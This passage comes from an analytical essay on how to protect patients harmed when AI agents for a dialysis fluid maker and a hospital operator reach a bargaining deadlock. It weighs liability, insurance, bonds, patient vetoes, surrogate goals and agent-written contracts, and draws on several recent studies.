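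A claim against the developer wouldn't add to either company's loss, so it would make the talks safer only if it led the developer to train its agents to avoid harming outsiders. That training could be valuable when the principal doesn't care about the patients, because the agents' concern for them wouldn't depend on the principal's instructions.

Patients also have to prove whose agent did what. If they could do this only one time in five, a company that owed half of their loss would expect to pay 90 instead of 450, and the probability of breakdown would be 1.6%. A court could multiply the damages by five to make up for this, but then more companies would be unable to pay.

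*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that people deploy AI agents through legal entities called "A-corps", partly so that victims can trace harm to a human principal. Limited liability would encourage owners to use the scheme, which the law might eventually require. The paper argues that existing legal doctrines would still expose owners to some claims, and that liability deters nobody when the owner couldn't practicably have prevented the harm. That is a weaker reason to limit the hospital operator's liability, because the operator could have changed its agent's instructions. An A-corp with only 100 to lose would pose the same problem as any company that can't pay for the harm it causes.

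#### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would make sure patients get paid even if a company is nearly bankrupt. Its effect on the probability of breakdown depends on the premium. Suppose each company owes half of the patients' loss, but an insurer covers all of it for a flat fee. The agents then have no more to lose from a breakdown than they had without liability, so the probability returns to 3.1%, and the two companies' insurers together pay out 27.8 on average per renewal. If the insurers leave each company to pay a tenth of the 450 it owes, the probability is 2.1%.

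An insurer could restore the full effect by charging for the danger as it builds up. If the danger is 1% per hour, charging each company 4.50 for every hour of the standoff would affect the agents as much as owing 450 in a breakdown, and would bring the probability back to 0.55%. The insurer would need to know how long the agents had been holding out and how dangerous each hour was. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) addresses this kind of measurement. It argues that earlier proposals for insuring AI agents took loss estimates as given, and tries to derive them from an agent's observed behaviour, its setting and the customer's exposure.

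Insurers may not do enough by themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that carelessness is usually a bigger problem when a policy covers harm to others, because people who might get hurt themselves always have some reason to be careful. Liability also limits what insurance can do. If the patients have no legal claim against either company, its insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to watch the agent.

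#### Bonds

A company could also put up money before the talks begin and lose it if deliveries stop. If each company posted a bond of 450, the danger would fall to 0.55%, as it does when each owes half, and nobody would have to sue to collect. A stoppage is also fairly easy to verify. But a company with only 100 couldn't post the bond, so the rule would either keep it out of the market or have to allow a smaller bond.

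*The Agent Economy* (2026) discusses a version in which AI agents post cryptocurrency as collateral. It recommends making an agent's human sponsor liable at first and gradually moving to insurance and collateral. It objects to sponsor liability partly because sponsors would keep tight control of their agents and limit what they could do, but that would be an advantage for the patients.

### Making a breakdown less harmful

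Suppose the expiring contract requires the manufacturer to keep delivering enough fluid to halve the patients' loss if the talks fail. As with the health ministry's rescue, the benefit to patients depends on whether the companies' losses also fall. If they don't, the patients' average loss falls from 27.8 to 13.9. But partial deliveries would probably reduce the companies' losses by bringing in revenue and reducing the need for emergency transfers. If deliveries halve those losses too, the probability of breakdown rises to 5.8%, and the patients' average loss falls only to 26.

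| Share of the original losses that remains | Patients' average loss if only their loss shrinks | Probability of breakdown if all losses shrink | Patients' average loss if all losses shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.8 | 3.1% | 27.8 |
| 50% | 13.9 | 5.8% | 26.0 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 10.2% | 22.9 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 18.8% | 16.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 42.9% | 0 |

Good interim terms would therefore protect the patients while still pressing the companies to settle. For instance, the contract could require full deliveries while both companies pay the state a daily fee.

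Two agents might also replace the breakdown with something better for themselves. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises work by DiGiovanni and colleagues on this idea. In its example, two countries want a territory worth 100, and each would lose 50 in a war. Each commits to replacing war with a particular outcome that is better for both, provided the other names the same outcome. Each also commits to bargaining just as it would have without the replacement. The replacement therefore changes the result only if they fail to reach a deal, and both are then better off than they would have been at war.

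DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, players have their own reasons to adopt such commitments. Each player is then guaranteed at least its payoff from the efficient deal it likes least. In the dialysis case that payoff is 4, the same as each agent's average in the symmetric contest. The companies would therefore be no worse off, and the patients would lose nothing if the replacement kept the deliveries going.

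These conditions are hard to meet, because the agents have to commit at the same time and each has to be certain that the other's commitment is real, perhaps by reading its source code. The guarantee also covers only the players. The two companies could replace an ordinary stoppage with one in which neither sues the other, so that each loses 45 instead of 90 while the patients still lose 900. If the agents then held out for longer because they had less to lose, the patients' average loss would rise from 27.8 to 52.

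### Giving outsiders a voice

A patients' association could send its own representative, possibly also an AI agent, to the talks. But taking part isn't much protection by itself. In the three-player trading game in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), every trade between two players changes which trades are still possible for the third. The companies could likewise make a deal that left the patients' representative with nothing useful to propose.

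A veto over the new contract would do little good in a dispute about price. Deliveries stop without a contract, so the representative would be threatening to inflict a loss of 900 on the people it represents. The veto would help more against the deal for a cheaper, lower-grade fluid, if blocking that deal would make the companies go back to the usual fluid.

In the price dispute, the patients need a veto over the stoppage, meaning a right to keep the old terms in force until a new contract is signed. The agents might then argue for months, but without harming the patients. The manufacturer would bear the cost if the old price had become too low, and might refuse to sign future contracts on those terms. The "veto" in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, by contrast, is a safeguard inside the AI system that gives outsiders no power of their own.

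A representative also has to decide what the patients want, and the patients may disagree with one another. In a later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) give each person or group a separate caring coefficient. They suggest giving priority to whoever would be worst off, or letting the members of a group vote.

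Voting can hide a concentrated loss. Suppose that 290 of the 300 patients could easily switch to another clinic and would lose 1 each, while the other ten couldn't and would lose 61 each. The total is still 900. If a vote set everyone's loss at the majority's figure of 1, the agent would count a total loss of only 300 and accept a 1.5% risk instead of 0.6%.

### Redirecting threats

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that others can threaten that goal instead of something the principal values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business. The owner tells the business's agent to treat the burning of $100 as just as bad as the advertisements. The threatener can then threaten to burn $100 of its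 own money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses to give in and the threatener carries out the threat, the business is unharmed.

They tested this on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. The agent was meant to give in to both equally often. A simple prompt explaining the idea worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best, followed closely by a three-step procedure. In separate prompts, the model checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and responded to the rewritten version without knowing about the original. This procedure had the fewest side effects in other situations, such as when money might burn for reasons unrelated to a threat.

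The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are old by 2026 standards. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and with that model the three-step procedure gave usable answers in 55 of the 101 scenarios. The methods may rank differently with newer models, which might follow the simple prompt better.

If the hospital's agent had a surrogate goal, the manufacturer's agent could threaten to burn 90 instead of stopping deliveries. Patients would then be safe even if the threat failed, but only as a by-product. The surrogate has to be harmless to the principal and leave the threatener as badly off as the original threat would. Cutting off another company's patients could meet both conditions, so the operator would have to insist on a surrogate that was also harmless to outsiders. Oesterheld and colleagues leave threats that involve a third player to future work.

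The dialysis talks also involve dangers that nobody chooses, such as a late truck. To remove them, the companies would have to guarantee deliveries and replace the risk of a stoppage with something like an hourly lottery that has a 1% chance of ending the talks and leaving each company 90 poorer. The agents could then test each other's nerve as before, without putting the patients at risk. But surrogate goals don't reduce the manufacturer's leverage, so an operator whose agent usually backs down would still pay the higher price.

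### Contracts between the agents

Many of these remedies need the two sides to make promises they can't easily break. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can write contracts that hold them to such promises. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a four-by-four board, using up a chip of the matching colour for every coloured square. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but without a contract they could break those promises, and on average they did 32% of the time.

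In one version, a separate model turned the negotiated terms into code that transferred the chips automatically. Across six models and 80 boards, this raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time with a coded contract and 61% with none. With a contract in ordinary language, which a model interpreted during play, both finished only 46% of the time. Agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer additional trades and often refused trades they still needed, saying the contract already covered them. Most models played each board only once per contract type, so the results for individual models are less reliable than the averages.

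When one player could finish alone and the other couldn't, the coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% without significantly changing the stronger player's. But the weaker player was a party to the contract and could refuse to sign. The game had no outsiders, and Wyse and colleagues measured success by the two players' scores.

A contract between the dialysis agents could help the patients or harm them. The companies could agree to settle any deadlock over price by tossing a coin, which would keep deliveries going. They could also agree not to claim damages from each other after a breakdown, which would put the patients in more danger. Because the patients would not have signed either contract, the companies could drop the coin toss whenever they both wanted to, unless the contract's terms or the law gave the patients rights under it.
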